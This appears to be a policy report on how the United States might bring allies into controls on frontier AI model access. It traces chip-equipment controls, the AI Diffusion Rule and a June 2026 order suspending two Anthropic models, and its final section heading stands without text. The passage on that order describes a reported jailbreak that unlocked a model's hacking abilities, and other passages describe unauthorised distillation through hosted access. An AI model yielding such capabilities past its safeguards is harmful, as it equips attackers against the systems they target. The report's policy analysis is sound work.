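# How the United States might bring allies into controls on access to frontier AI models

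## What model-access controls are and why allies matter

A model-access control is a government restriction on who may obtain an advanced AI model or use it over a network. The United States has long required licences to export civilian goods with military uses, and since October 2022 it has used this licensing system to keep advanced chips, and the equipment that makes them, out of China. In June 2026 it applied the system to AI models. The Commerce Department told Anthropic, an American developer, that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched the models off for everybody. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how businesses and government users in allied countries lost access without warning. The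 department lifted the restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

Washington needed no foreign government's consent for any of this. But whether such an order keeps a capability away from China for long depends a good deal on other governments.

### Models, weights and hosted access

A trained AI model is, physically, a large file of numbers called weights, which are set during training. Anyone with a copy of the file and enough chips can run the model without its developer. Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, estimates that the file for a leading model is several terabytes, which makes it awkward but not impossible to steal. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (Toner, 2026), she points out that a thief gains the model's abilities without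 the expert team, the months of research or the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into it, and can then modify it at will.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time, so which models qualify changes as the technology advances. Very few firms make them. Woodward and Rogoyski count only two "producer states", the United States and China, which together control about 90 per cent of the computing power behind frontier systems.

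Most customers have hosted access to a model and never receive its weights. They send a request over the internet, usually through an application programming interface (API, the standard channel by which one program calls another), and the model runs on the provider's servers and returns an answer. The provider can monitor the traffic, refuse a request or close the account. Developers of open-weight models instead publish the weights for anyone to download, after which no one can cut off access. Meta and other American firms pioneered such releases, but Chinese firms such as Moonshot and Alibaba now lead them.

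### Three ways for capability to cross a border

Someone can obtain a copy of a model's weights through a licensed sale, theft or open publication, and in each case they keep the model for good. The United States first tried to control weights in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025), the rule covered only the most advanced closed models, meaning those whose developers keep the weights private, and gave easier terms to a group of allies and partners. The Trump administration soon announced that it would not enforce the rule.

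With hosted access, a user abroad can have a frontier model write software or look for security flaws while the weights stay on a server in the United States. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as access to a capability rather than possession of a technology.

Hosted access also allows distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another. In its simplest form, a developer sends a stronger model many carefully chosen problems and trains a weaker model on the answers. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, adds that the stronger model can clean a rival's training data and grade the weaker model's attempts. Much of the work then runs on American chips instead of the rival's own. Developers routinely distil their own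 models to make cheaper versions. The US government objects to Chinese firms distilling American models without permission, and Anthropic and OpenAI accuse several of them of doing so on a large scale.

Distillation mainly gives a developer training data, not a complete copy of a model. The developer still needs chips, engineers and a base model to improve. Toner therefore doubts that distillation is the main reason Chinese firms stay close behind American ones, while CNAS regards it as already a serious strategic threat. Public evidence does not settle how much distillation helps, because nobody outside a Chinese lab can train its model with and without the distilled data to compare the results.

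A company barred from buying advanced chips can rent time on chips in someone else's data centre, train its own model there without using an American one, and take the finished weights home. American rules call this "remote access", which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains as using the computing power of another company's chips without receiving the chips, software or technology. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand climbed into the top ten importers of AI chips as Washington tightened chip sales to China, partly because data centres in those countries could sell computing time to Chinese firms.

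The three routes differ in how much a government can undo afterwards. A provider can end hosted access within hours, but it can't recover answers already collected for distillation. A data centre can end a customer's rental of computing power, but the customer keeps any model it has already trained. If someone has copied a model's weights, no one can recall them.

### How an export control works

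The relevant rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods, software and technology with military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs them. In a guide for exporters, BIS (2020) reduces the system to four questions: what is the item, where is it going, who will receive it, and what will they do with it?

BIS keeps a list of controlled goods, software and technology, each with a code. Exporters check the code against a country chart to see whether they need a licence (government permission) to export to a given destination. The rules are generally strictest for countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), including China and Russia. BIS also keeps an Entity List of people and organisations that it reasonably believes are involved in activities against American security or foreign policy interests, or pose a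 significant risk of becoming involved. A sale to one of them can need a licence even if the same sale to another buyer in the same country would not. Some uses trigger a licence requirement for almost any item. Weapons of mass destruction are the long-standing example, and in October 2022 BIS added the production of advanced chips in China. BIS can also tell a single company by letter that stated transactions need a licence. Exporters call this an is-informed letter, and the Commerce Department sent one to Anthropic.

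American export rules still apply after the first sale. Suppose a Californian firm ships a server full of advanced AI chips to a buyer in Osaka. If the buyer sends it on to Shanghai, that is a re-export, and it needs an American licence much as a direct shipment would. If the buyer hands it to a different user in Japan, that is an in-country transfer, which can need one too. Since October 2023 the rules have also covered advanced chips bound for third countries, such as Japan, when they are for a company headquartered in China.

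The rules also cover some transfers inside the United States and some goods made abroad. Under BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, an American company that shows controlled technology or source code to a foreign engineer in its California office has made a "deemed export" to the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. This is why the June 2026 order covered Anthropic's foreign staff. The foreign direct product rule applies American controls to certain goods made abroad by foreign companies if American technology or American-designed equipment went into making them. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority* (Allen and Goldston, 2025), an analysis for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, describes a December 2024 version that covers foreign chipmaking equipment containing any chip made with American tools, which in practice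 means any chip in the world.

Export controls suit physical goods better than access to a hosted model. A person who queries a hosted model receives an answer, while the weights and source code stay on the server. For years the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) advised that providing computing capacity as a service "would not be subject to the EAR" (the Export Administration Regulations), because the provider sends the user no item. Lawyers at Mayer Brown therefore called it novel for the Commerce Department to treat access to a model as an export (*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, Mondaq, 2026). Open-weight models are hard to control for a different reason. BIS leaves software outside the EAR once its owner has made it available to the public without restriction, and no licence requirement can recall a file that thousands of people have downloaded.

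### Allies as rival suppliers, allies as customers and hosts

Chipmaking equipment shows why export controls need allies. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the latest generation of them. Japanese firms are strong in other steps of chipmaking. If Washington alone forbids sales to China, a Chinese chipmaker can place some of its orders in the Netherlands or Japan instead, so the American manufacturer loses business and the chipmaker still gets equipment. Soon after the October 2022 rules, a US official quoted by Allen and Goldston conceded that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us".

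Washington wants allies to refuse the same sales that American firms must refuse. To do so, an ally needs a law that lets it restrict the same chipmaking machines, officials who can enforce that law, and a willingness to accept lost sales and Chinese anger. Japan and the Netherlands agreed to do part of this in a 2023 deal with Washington, and Japan added advanced lithography equipment to its control list that July.

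The reverse is true of frontier models. American firms are the main suppliers, and no ally has a company ready to sell an equivalent when Anthropic or OpenAI is barred from selling. An American order takes effect immediately and everywhere, as the June 2026 episode showed. Allies cannot undermine it by selling substitutes, so there is little point in asking them not to sell. They matter because of what happens after a model or chip leaves an American firm's control.

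Model-access controls depend partly on customers in allied countries. A bank in Frankfurt with a legitimate account can share it with a subsidiary or contractor in China, so Washington would want allied customers to know who is using their access and to keep it from firms under Chinese control. The controls depend more on intermediaries, the clouds, resellers and other companies between a developer and the final user. CNAS notes that when someone uses Anthropic's Claude through Amazon's cloud, the request goes to Amazon, and Anthropic may see little or none of it. An intermediary in an allied country is subject to that country's privacy and commercial law, so the government there has a say in whether the intermediary must identify its customers or report suspicious ones.

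Controls on data centres depend even more on the host country. Data centres hold chips that a Chinese firm might rent, and may sometimes hold model weights. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule that requires a licence when advanced chips serve a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China or other D:5 countries large amounts of computing power (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026). On paper the rule binds foreign operators directly, but American officials abroad have to work within the host's laws as far as possible, and operators who comply with American rules must still obey local ones. Washington would therefore want the host to inspect data centres, share records, and punish breaches under its own law.

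Customers that fear losing access have a reason to find another supplier or build their own, and in this respect model-access controls begin to resemble equipment controls. Woodward and Rogoyski draw a parallel with satellite navigation. The United States degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, and after it stopped in 2000 it could still deny the service in a crisis. Europe, though an ally throughout, paid for its own system, Galileo. Some European politicians reacted similarly to the events of June 2026. CEPA's *US AI export controls cause furor* quotes Aura Salla, a member of the European Parliament and former Meta executive, who called for Europe to build its own frontier AI rather than rely on access that a foreign government can switch off overnight.

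The cost of building a frontier model is growing by a factor of 2 to 3.5 a year, and Woodward and Rogoyski judge that most states cannot train models at the leaders' pace. For now, a country that loses access to American models is more likely to turn to a Chinese open-weight model, though these are weaker than the best American ones. In July 2026 the British and American government AI institutes tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 on a simulated corporate network that takes 32 steps to break into fully. It reached step 17 on average, against 28.5 for the leading American models, and finished once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven times. The testers had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have got that performance from them. A government that has lost access to the best model may well accept a somewhat weaker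 one because nobody can take it away.

Washington wants its allies to enforce its controls on model access and to keep buying American AI, and these goals are in tension. *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models* (Kerry, 2026) contrasts the June order with the administration's own campaign to export American AI. A milder policy has the same problem. *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (Chicago Policy Review, 2026) foresees "capability tiering", in which different countries receive different versions of the same American system, and an ally on a lower tier has less reason to enforce the arrangement.

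The Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan are suppliers as well as customers, and hold essential parts of the supply chain for the chips that run American models. An ally that Washington asks to police model access can bring its chip industry into the negotiations, and may expect something in return for cooperating on both chips and models.

The controls began with hardware and reached model weights a little over two years later:

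- October 2022: the United States restricts exports of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.
- July 2023: Japan adds advanced chipmaking equipment to its own control list.
- January 2025: BIS issues the first controls on the weights of closed models.
- June 2026: the Commerce Department restricts foreign access to two Anthropic models for eighteen days.
- November 2026: BIS extends its controls to chips that foreign data centres rent out, and rescinds the January 2025 rule.

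## How allies joined the controls on chipmaking equipment

The October 2022 rules restricted American toolmakers but left most of their foreign competitors' sales unaffected. Five companies supply 80 to 85 per cent of the world's chipmaking equipment, according to *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA are American, ASML is Dutch and Tokyo Electron is Japanese. The rules also required any American person or company to get a licence before helping a Chinese plant make advanced chips. American toolmakers therefore had to stop servicing machines in those plants, while Dutch and Japanese engineers continued to do so.

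In less than a year, the United States got two allied governments to write their own rules, which were narrower than the American ones.

### The 2023 arrangement with Japan and the Netherlands

The Dutch government had already been keeping ASML from selling its extreme ultraviolet machines to China since 2019, as Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised* recounts. Washington now wanted to cover the generation below, the deep ultraviolet (DUV) immersion machines, which print through a film of water and which a determined chipmaker can use well beyond their intended limits. It also wanted Japan to control tools for other steps, such as etching and depositing layers of material on the silicon.

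In early 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding on controlling chipmaking equipment. They published no text, so outsiders know about it from press reports and from what Japan and the Netherlands did next. China tried to prevent it. Allen and Goldston quote China's ambassador to the Netherlands, Tan Jian, who warned that "China won't just swallow this".

Japan then required licences for 23 types of equipment under its 1949 foreign trade law. The Dutch government announced its measure on 30 June 2023 and brought it into force on 1 September. Neither country could wait for the usual channel, the Wassenaar Arrangement, because its members agree common control lists by consensus, Russia is a member, and a new entry can take three years. The Netherlands relied on a clause of EU law that lets EU member states control unlisted goods to protect public security.

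The Dutch measure was much milder than its American counterpart. It requires a licence for exports to anywhere outside the European Union (Baker McKenzie, 2023), so it does not single out China. Dutch officials judge each application on its merits, whereas American officials generally presume they will refuse when the buyer is an advanced Chinese plant.

The controls then expanded in steps. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted ASML's three best immersion machines, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i. The United States required its own licence for the older NXT:1980i, but only for shipments to certain advanced plants. In September 2024 the Dutch extended their licensing to more DUV models (Export Compliance Daily, *Netherlands Expands Chip Equipment Controls; ASML Expects No Impact*, 2024). The trade minister, Reinette Klever, presented this as a Dutch security decision. In remarks that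 Silicon Semiconductor published, she said the country's leading position in the field "entails certain responsibilities".

### How the December 2024 rule put pressure on other countries

By late 2024 American officials were worried that suppliers in other countries could sell chipmaking equipment to China. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said she had to "make damn sure China can't just buy this stuff from Japan or Korea". On 2 December her department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which extended American jurisdiction to machines that foreign companies build abroad.

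The rule can cover a foreign machine if its maker used American technology to design it, or if the factory that built it runs on American-designed equipment. It also covers a machine that contains a chip from such a factory, as nearly all do. BIS tells exporters to treat even one chip as a warning sign that a machine is covered.

One rule covers a short list of tools for making advanced chips when the tools are bound for Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. A second rule covers a much wider range of equipment, but only in dealings with certain Chinese companies on the Entity List. Covington counted 16 such companies at the outset.

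The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) then exempted 33 friendly countries, including Japan, the Netherlands and Germany, which it lists in *Supplement No. 4 to Part 742*. Companies there can ship the short-listed tools without an American licence, and the wider rule generally does not apply to them either. For the short-listed tools, BIS also exempted any other country that has "implemented equivalent controls". Neither exemption covers a seller whose parent company is headquartered in China or another embargoed country.

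Suppose a Japanese company makes an etching machine of a type on the short list, and a chip plant in Shanghai orders one. The machine's control unit contains a chip that a Taiwanese factory made with American tools, so the rule covers the machine wherever it is assembled. If the company ships it from Japan, it needs to comply only with Japanese law and needs no American licence, because Japan is on the list of exempt countries. If its subsidiary ships an identical machine from a factory in Malaysia, the subsidiary needs a licence from BIS, because Malaysia is not on that list and has no equivalent controls. If Malaysia adopted such controls, the subsidiary would no longer need the licence. A Chinese-owned firm would need an American licence even if it shipped the machine from Japan.

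The rule put pressure on governments by giving them a choice. A government could license these exports itself, keeping control of the decisions and gaining whatever goodwill came with that, or it could leave BIS to decide for its companies. Licensing the exports itself is plainly better for a government that intends to restrict the sales anyway.

It is less clear how much of this pressure Japan and the Netherlands felt. They had acted more than a year earlier, so the rule did not cause their 2023 measures, though they may well have expected something like it. BIS said it listed governments that belong to the multilateral control regimes and have the legal authority to restrict the key tools. The list includes Iceland and Latvia, which have no significant toolmakers, so it is not a strict record of who had matched American controls. According to the House committee, Japan and the Netherlands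 got their exemption and kept similar country-wide controls of their own after American diplomacy. Both governments know that BIS granted the exemption by regulation and can withdraw it the same way.

### South Korea and high-bandwidth memory

South Korea is not among the 33 exempt countries, so Korean-made tools on the short list need an American licence to go to China unless Seoul adopts equivalent controls.

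Memory chips have no such exemption. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacks of memory chips that sit beside an AI processor and feed it data, and two Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the world's supply. The December 2024 rules controlled HBM for the first time. They cover stacks that can move more than 2 gigabytes of data per second for each square millimetre they occupy. A stack of 100 square millimetres that moves 800 gigabytes a second reaches 8, four times the limit. BIS set the limit low enough to cover every type of HBM then in production.

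The United States controls foreign-made stacks through an older direct product rule, the one for advanced computing chips. The list of 33 exempt countries applies only to equipment, so a Korean stack bound for China needs an American licence even if the South Korean government disagrees. According to Covington, BIS presumes it will refuse a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China or another embargoed country, and presumes it will approve one for other companies' operations there. A narrow exception lets firms from the United States and a group of friendly countries ship slower stacks, those scoring under 3.3, directly to a packaging plant.

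Washington could be blunter here than with ASML because it did not need a Korean statute or Korean licensing officers. It only needed SK Hynix and Samsung to obey BIS, and both companies depend on American tools.

The control seems to have restricted something China badly needs. Estimates of how many of its best AI chips Huawei would make in 2025 varied widely. American officials said no more than 200,000, press reports said about 250,000, and one analysis said 800,000. But that analysis attributed its high figure to stockpiled memory and projected that output would drop to about 300,000 in 2026 if HBM stayed scarce.

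### China's retaliation and the toolmakers' sales

China responded to the December 2024 rules by banning exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and restricting graphite exports, as Holland & Knight (2024) reported. Chip and defence manufacturers need these minerals. The ban applied to the United States rather than the Netherlands or Japan, despite the ambassador's warning.

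Beijing has since issued a decree that is better suited for use against the allies. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerdsma (2026), told parliament in June 2026 that the decree allows countermeasures against what Beijing regards as unlawful extraterritorial laws. China has said it will list foreign organisations and individuals who help to carry out such laws. A Dutch company that stopped servicing machines in China to comply with an American rule would be an obvious candidate for the list, though the minister declined to speculate about whether that would happen.

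Despite the controls, the toolmakers' sales to China rose in the first two years. The five companies took $38 billion there in 2024, 39 per cent of their worldwide revenue and 66 per cent more than in 2022. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024. Chinese customers were buying ahead of further restrictions and buying whatever the rules still allowed. After the Dutch restricted the NXT:2050i and 2100i, Chinese orders for those machines fell to zero, while orders for the unrestricted 1980i nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024.

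The allied firms also did better than the American ones in sales to Chinese companies that were on an American restricted list at the time. The House committee found that the three American toolmakers' sales to these companies fell by 56 per cent between 2022 and 2024, to $786 million. Over the same period the two foreign firms' sales to them more than tripled, and in 2024 Tokyo Electron's were $1.23 billion and ASML's $2.98 billion. The foreign firms did not need an American licence for most of these sales. The committee did not examine whether any sale broke the law, and it accuses neither firm of a breach.

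China's share of ASML's revenue has since fallen, standing at 19 per cent in the first nine months of 2026. A share can fall because sales elsewhere are growing, so the drop is a poor measure of what the controls cost. Larger losses could come from a bill now before Congress, which would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). JPMorgan expects that the bill would cut the company's 2028 revenue by about 10 per cent.

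### What the shared controls achieved and where they leaked

The ban on extreme ultraviolet machines has held, and it is the most important part of the package. Without these machines, Chinese chipmakers must make advanced chips on deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which have to pass over the same layer repeatedly. The Hindustan Times article, which opposes tighter controls, reports an industry guess that about 40 per cent of the chips on each wafer are usable, compared with the normal 80. It also quotes David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, as saying the Chinese firms "are not able to shrink any more" with the tools they have.

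The House committee wants far stricter rules and has reason to play down the present ones, so its concessions about China's limited progress carry some weight. It found that SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, has expanded its advanced production only a little since Washington put it on the Entity List in 2020. It compared Huawei's few hundred thousand AI chips in 2025 with the more than 14 million that it expected American companies to produce and deploy in the United States, many of them two to four times as powerful. Nobody knows how much of this gap is due to the equipment controls and how much to the separate bans on chips and memory, or to SMIC's own difficulties.

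The leaks are easier to document:

- **Older machines.** A Chinese plant could buy the 1980i for ordinary chips and use it to make 7-nanometre ones, slowly and at a loss of yield. By one estimate Chinese plants now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023.
- **New names.** Lam Research's sales to listed Chinese companies fell by about $900 million from 2023 to 2024, while its sales to companies that Washington had not yet listed rose by about $2 billion. Washington added several of these to its lists in December 2024.
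- **Servicing.** ASML and Tokyo Electron could go on maintaining machines in plants that American engineers had to leave.
- **American licences.** After SMIC went on the Entity List, one toolmaker applied for 196 licences to supply it, and BIS approved 110 and refused 22.

Allies were reluctant partly because Washington was asking the Dutch to refuse business while it was approving a fair amount of business for American companies.

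### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which would write the equipment controls into law and set a deadline for allies to match them. According to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*, the bill would ban sales of DUV immersion machines to any buyer in China. It would also name five Chinese companies (SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong and the memory makers CXMT and YMTC) and presume refusal of licenses for anything that goes to their plants, including spare parts and repairs.

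American officials would have 150 days to persuade allied governments to adopt the same controls. The Senate version allows up to 90 more days, for a total of about eight months. If the talks fail, the Commerce Department would have to apply American restrictions to the foreign machines through the foreign direct product rule. In effect, Congress would end the exemption that Japan and the Netherlands have had since December 2024.

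The sponsors have already scaled the bill back under pressure from allies and American firms, as Reuters' *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure* reported. They dropped a country-wide ban on one kind of etching tool but kept the lithography ban.

The servicing clause may be the most powerful, or it may do very little. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that some experts expect unserviced machines to stop working within a year. It also notes that ASML's and Tokyo Electron's machines in China are serviced mostly by locally hired Chinese engineers, who would still be there if the firms left. Spare parts are a harder problem for China, and no one seems to know whether independent suppliers of parts such as laser light sources would have to stop as well.

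The Dutch government objects chiefly to the principle of the bill. In May, Sjoerdsma (2026) answered parliamentary questions on it in *Vragen van het lid Hoogeveen (JA21) aan de Ministers van Buitenlandse Handel*, writing that the Netherlands shares its partners' security concerns, that each country is responsible for its own export controls, and that Dutch policy is "surgical" (*chirurgisch*) and does not treat any export control as an export ban. Sjoerdsma took the complaint to the US Commerce Secretary and members of Congress in June (Sterling and Alper, in *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*). By late November, the Dutch foreign minister, visiting Beijing, said outright that the aim was to stop the bill from passing.

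Germany has also raised objections, and some Europeans see a double standard because Washington has let American firms sell some AI chips to China while trying to block sales of European machines there. Freedom Bunker's *America's China Chip Crackdown Pits US Security Hawks Against Dutch Tech Giant* (2026) reports these complaints along with a more basic one, that Europe's main security worry is Russia. ASML's finance chief argues that a ban would only speed up the progress of China's own toolmakers. Their share of equipment sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, mostly after the controls began. This is consistent with his argument but doesn't prove it, because Beijing had made domestic chip tools a national goal by 2015, well before the controls.

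None of this has led to a break. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on chip and AI supply chains, during the quarrel, according to Tom's Hardware's *US secures Netherlands for Pax Silica alliance in key win* (2026).

In early December 2026 the bill was not yet law. Its sponsors want to attach it to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes. The office of Senator Pete Ricketts, a lead sponsor, expects to succeed, according to *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026). The final vote should come before the year-end recess, according to a Taiwanese news report of 5 December, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026). It adds that when the EU complained, the White House replied that Congress was responsible for the bill.

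### Which of these conditions carry over to models

The few companies that made chipmaking equipment were in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan, so Washington had to persuade only two friendly governments. Frontier models have even fewer suppliers, and the leading ones outside China are American. But controlling access to them requires help from cloud companies, resellers and data-centre operators in dozens of countries, and agreement from the Netherlands and Japan would cover only a small share of these. Customers also have an alternative to American models. No other company can supply an extreme ultraviolet machine if ASML refuses, but a customer who loses access to an American model can download a Chinese one.

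Chipmaking equipment was also easy to identify, which helped the controls. A lithography machine has a model number and a known address, and it needs regular visits from engineers. The House committee could count the 1980i orders year by year. Even so, Chinese buyers got round the rules by ordering the next model down or using a company with a different name. A query to a hosted model doesn't go through customs, and the provider may know only the reseller that sent it. Using a new company name would be much easier for a buyer who needs only an account and a password. The chips in a data centre are the closest equivalent to a lithography machine, so the equipment precedent is most likely to be useful for controlling them.

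Washington could control foreign chipmaking machines because they contained American technology, and a month after the December 2024 rule it tried the same technique on model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule. It hardly needs the technique for hosted access, since the developer is American and can cut off a whole country within hours. If anything, the threat of cutting off access is too easy to carry out. The December 2024 rule worked as an offer because it exempted countries with "equivalent controls", which meant licences for a list of machines, so governments knew what they had to do. To write the same exemption for models, BIS would have to define how carefully a cloud provider in Frankfurt or Osaka must check its customers for a country's controls to count as equivalent.

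## How the United States has controlled AI models so far

BIS has written an exemption for allies into a control on AI models only once, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government never enforced. When the Commerce Department did restrict a model, in June 2026, it sent a letter to one company and made no exception for allies.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Biden administration announced the AI Diffusion Rule on 13 January 2025, a week before it left office. Until then, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had aimed its chip controls mainly at China. The new rule required a licence to export advanced chips, or the weights of the most advanced closed models, to any country.

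BIS gave model weights their own entry on the control list, 4E091. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the entry covered any closed model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. BIS used training computation as a stand-in for a model's capability. The threshold was about double the computation used to train the leading models at the time, so the entry initially covered no models.

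BIS left open-weight models out of the control. It also exempted any closed model whose training took less computation than a developer would need to match the best open-weight model, so the effective threshold would have risen as open-weight models improved. Companies could build closed models on top of open ones without a licence, unless the extra training came to more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or a quarter of the total, whichever was higher. For example, if a company added 3 × 10^25 operations to an open-weight model that had needed 2 × 10^26, the addition would exceed the fixed figure but make up only 13 per cent of the total, so the new model would remain outside the control.

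The rule sorted countries into three tiers. Tier 1 was the United States and 18 allies and partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Tier 3 was Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo. All other countries were in Tier 2, including 17 of the European Union's 27 members. One of the 17 was Latvia, which BIS had exempted from its chipmaking-equipment rule six weeks earlier.

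The controls on model weights depended more on a company's nationality than on the location of its servers. An American cloud company could have stored a controlled model in a Warsaw data centre without a licence, provided the site met BIS's security standards. A Polish cloud company, also in Warsaw, would have needed a licence, which BIS would have refused by default. Polish customers could still have used the model over the internet, because the rule controlled copies of the weights but not hosted access.

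The chip provisions came closer to a bargain with other governments. A Tier 2 country could import about 50,000 high-end chips in total over the rule's set period, and could double that quota if its government gave Washington certain assurances. Companies from Tier 1 countries could buy chips without a licence for use in those countries, but they had to certify that they would not rent out enough computing power to train a 4E091-level model to any company from outside Tier 1. BIS was in effect making allied companies enforce its policy as a condition of buying American chips. The *AI Diffusion Rule* also added a warning sign for cloud providers that help train a controlled model for a customer with a parent company outside Tier 1.

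BIS extended the control to some models that foreign companies make. A new foreign direct product rule put weights above the threshold under American jurisdiction if a developer abroad had trained them on controlled chips. A French company that trained such a model in France on American chips could have sent the weights to a Japanese company without an American licence, but it would have needed a licence to send them to an Indian company, and BIS would have refused that licence by default.

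According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), American industry and some allies and partners protested. Allies had reason to object, since most EU governments learned that Washington trusted them less than it trusted their neighbours, and even the favoured ones faced American rules on whom their own companies could supply.

### From non-enforcement to rescission

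Companies were due to comply from 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, which it called "ill-conceived and counterproductive", and would write a replacement.

The rule itself remained legally in effect. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the rescission announcement in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026). The department had published two versions, one saying that it had "announced" a rescission and the other that it had "initiated" one. It told the GAO that the second was accurate and that the process had only begun. A year later, it had taken none of the formal steps to rescind the rule. The GAO concluded that the department should have sent its non-enforcement policy to Congress as a separate rule.

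BIS formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, in the same rule that extended its controls to chips that foreign data centres rent out. It deleted 4E091 and several of the licence exceptions but kept the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so a foreign-made chip can still fall under American jurisdiction wherever it is going.

Nobody therefore knows how a published control on model weights would work in practice, or whether the 18 favoured governments would have helped to enforce it.

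### The order of 12 June 2026

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI and security. According to a law-firm commentary on Mondaq, developers may give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release so that officials can look for dangerous capabilities, chiefly in hacking. The order expressly creates no licensing or permit requirement.

Days later Anthropic released Fable 5, essentially Mythos 5 with safeguards added for the general public. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported that Amazon and five other companies testing Fable 5 found a jailbreak, a way around those safeguards, that gave access to Mythos 5's full hacking abilities.

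The is-informed letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. It required a licence for access by any foreign person, a term that in these rules covers companies incorporated abroad and anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The requirement applied to a Canadian programmer in Toronto and to one on a work visa in Anthropic's San Francisco office.

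According to the Mondaq commentary, Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, too little time to sort its users by nationality, and an error could have meant an unlicensed export. Anthropic announced the shutdown of both models in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) and said its older models would stay available.

The two sides disagree about how serious the jailbreak was. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead AI adviser, who said the technique enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or pull the model. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence. It said the technique amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and that this found a few minor, known vulnerabilities that OpenAI's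 GPT-5.5 could also find.

Anthropic had an obvious commercial interest in downplaying the finding. But it described its pre-release tests, in which the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private groups spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that defeats them all. It conceded that somebody would probably find one eventually. Its main objection was that no developer could release anything if officials withdrew a model over every narrow jailbreak.

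### Partial exemption and withdrawal

Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He dropped the Mythos 5 licence requirement for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Everyone else still needed a licence, and the restrictions on Fable 5 did not change. He also reserved the right to alter the list "at any time".

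Anthropic described the approved group as American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The first exemption therefore restored access for a Canadian employee of an approved American utility, but not for a similar utility in Ontario. The Diffusion Rule had offered much more, since BIS would have let Canadian companies hold the model weights themselves.

Four days later Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Miller reports that he said BIS had evaluated the diversion risks "now presented" by the models. According to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, Anthropic had agreed to security commitments, and access began to return on 1 July. Axios noted at the time of the partial exemption that it was unclear how Anthropic had dealt with the original concerns. The department published no test that a model must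 pass, so developers and allied governments can't learn from the episode what would trigger or end a future order.

### GPT-5.6 and the voluntary review

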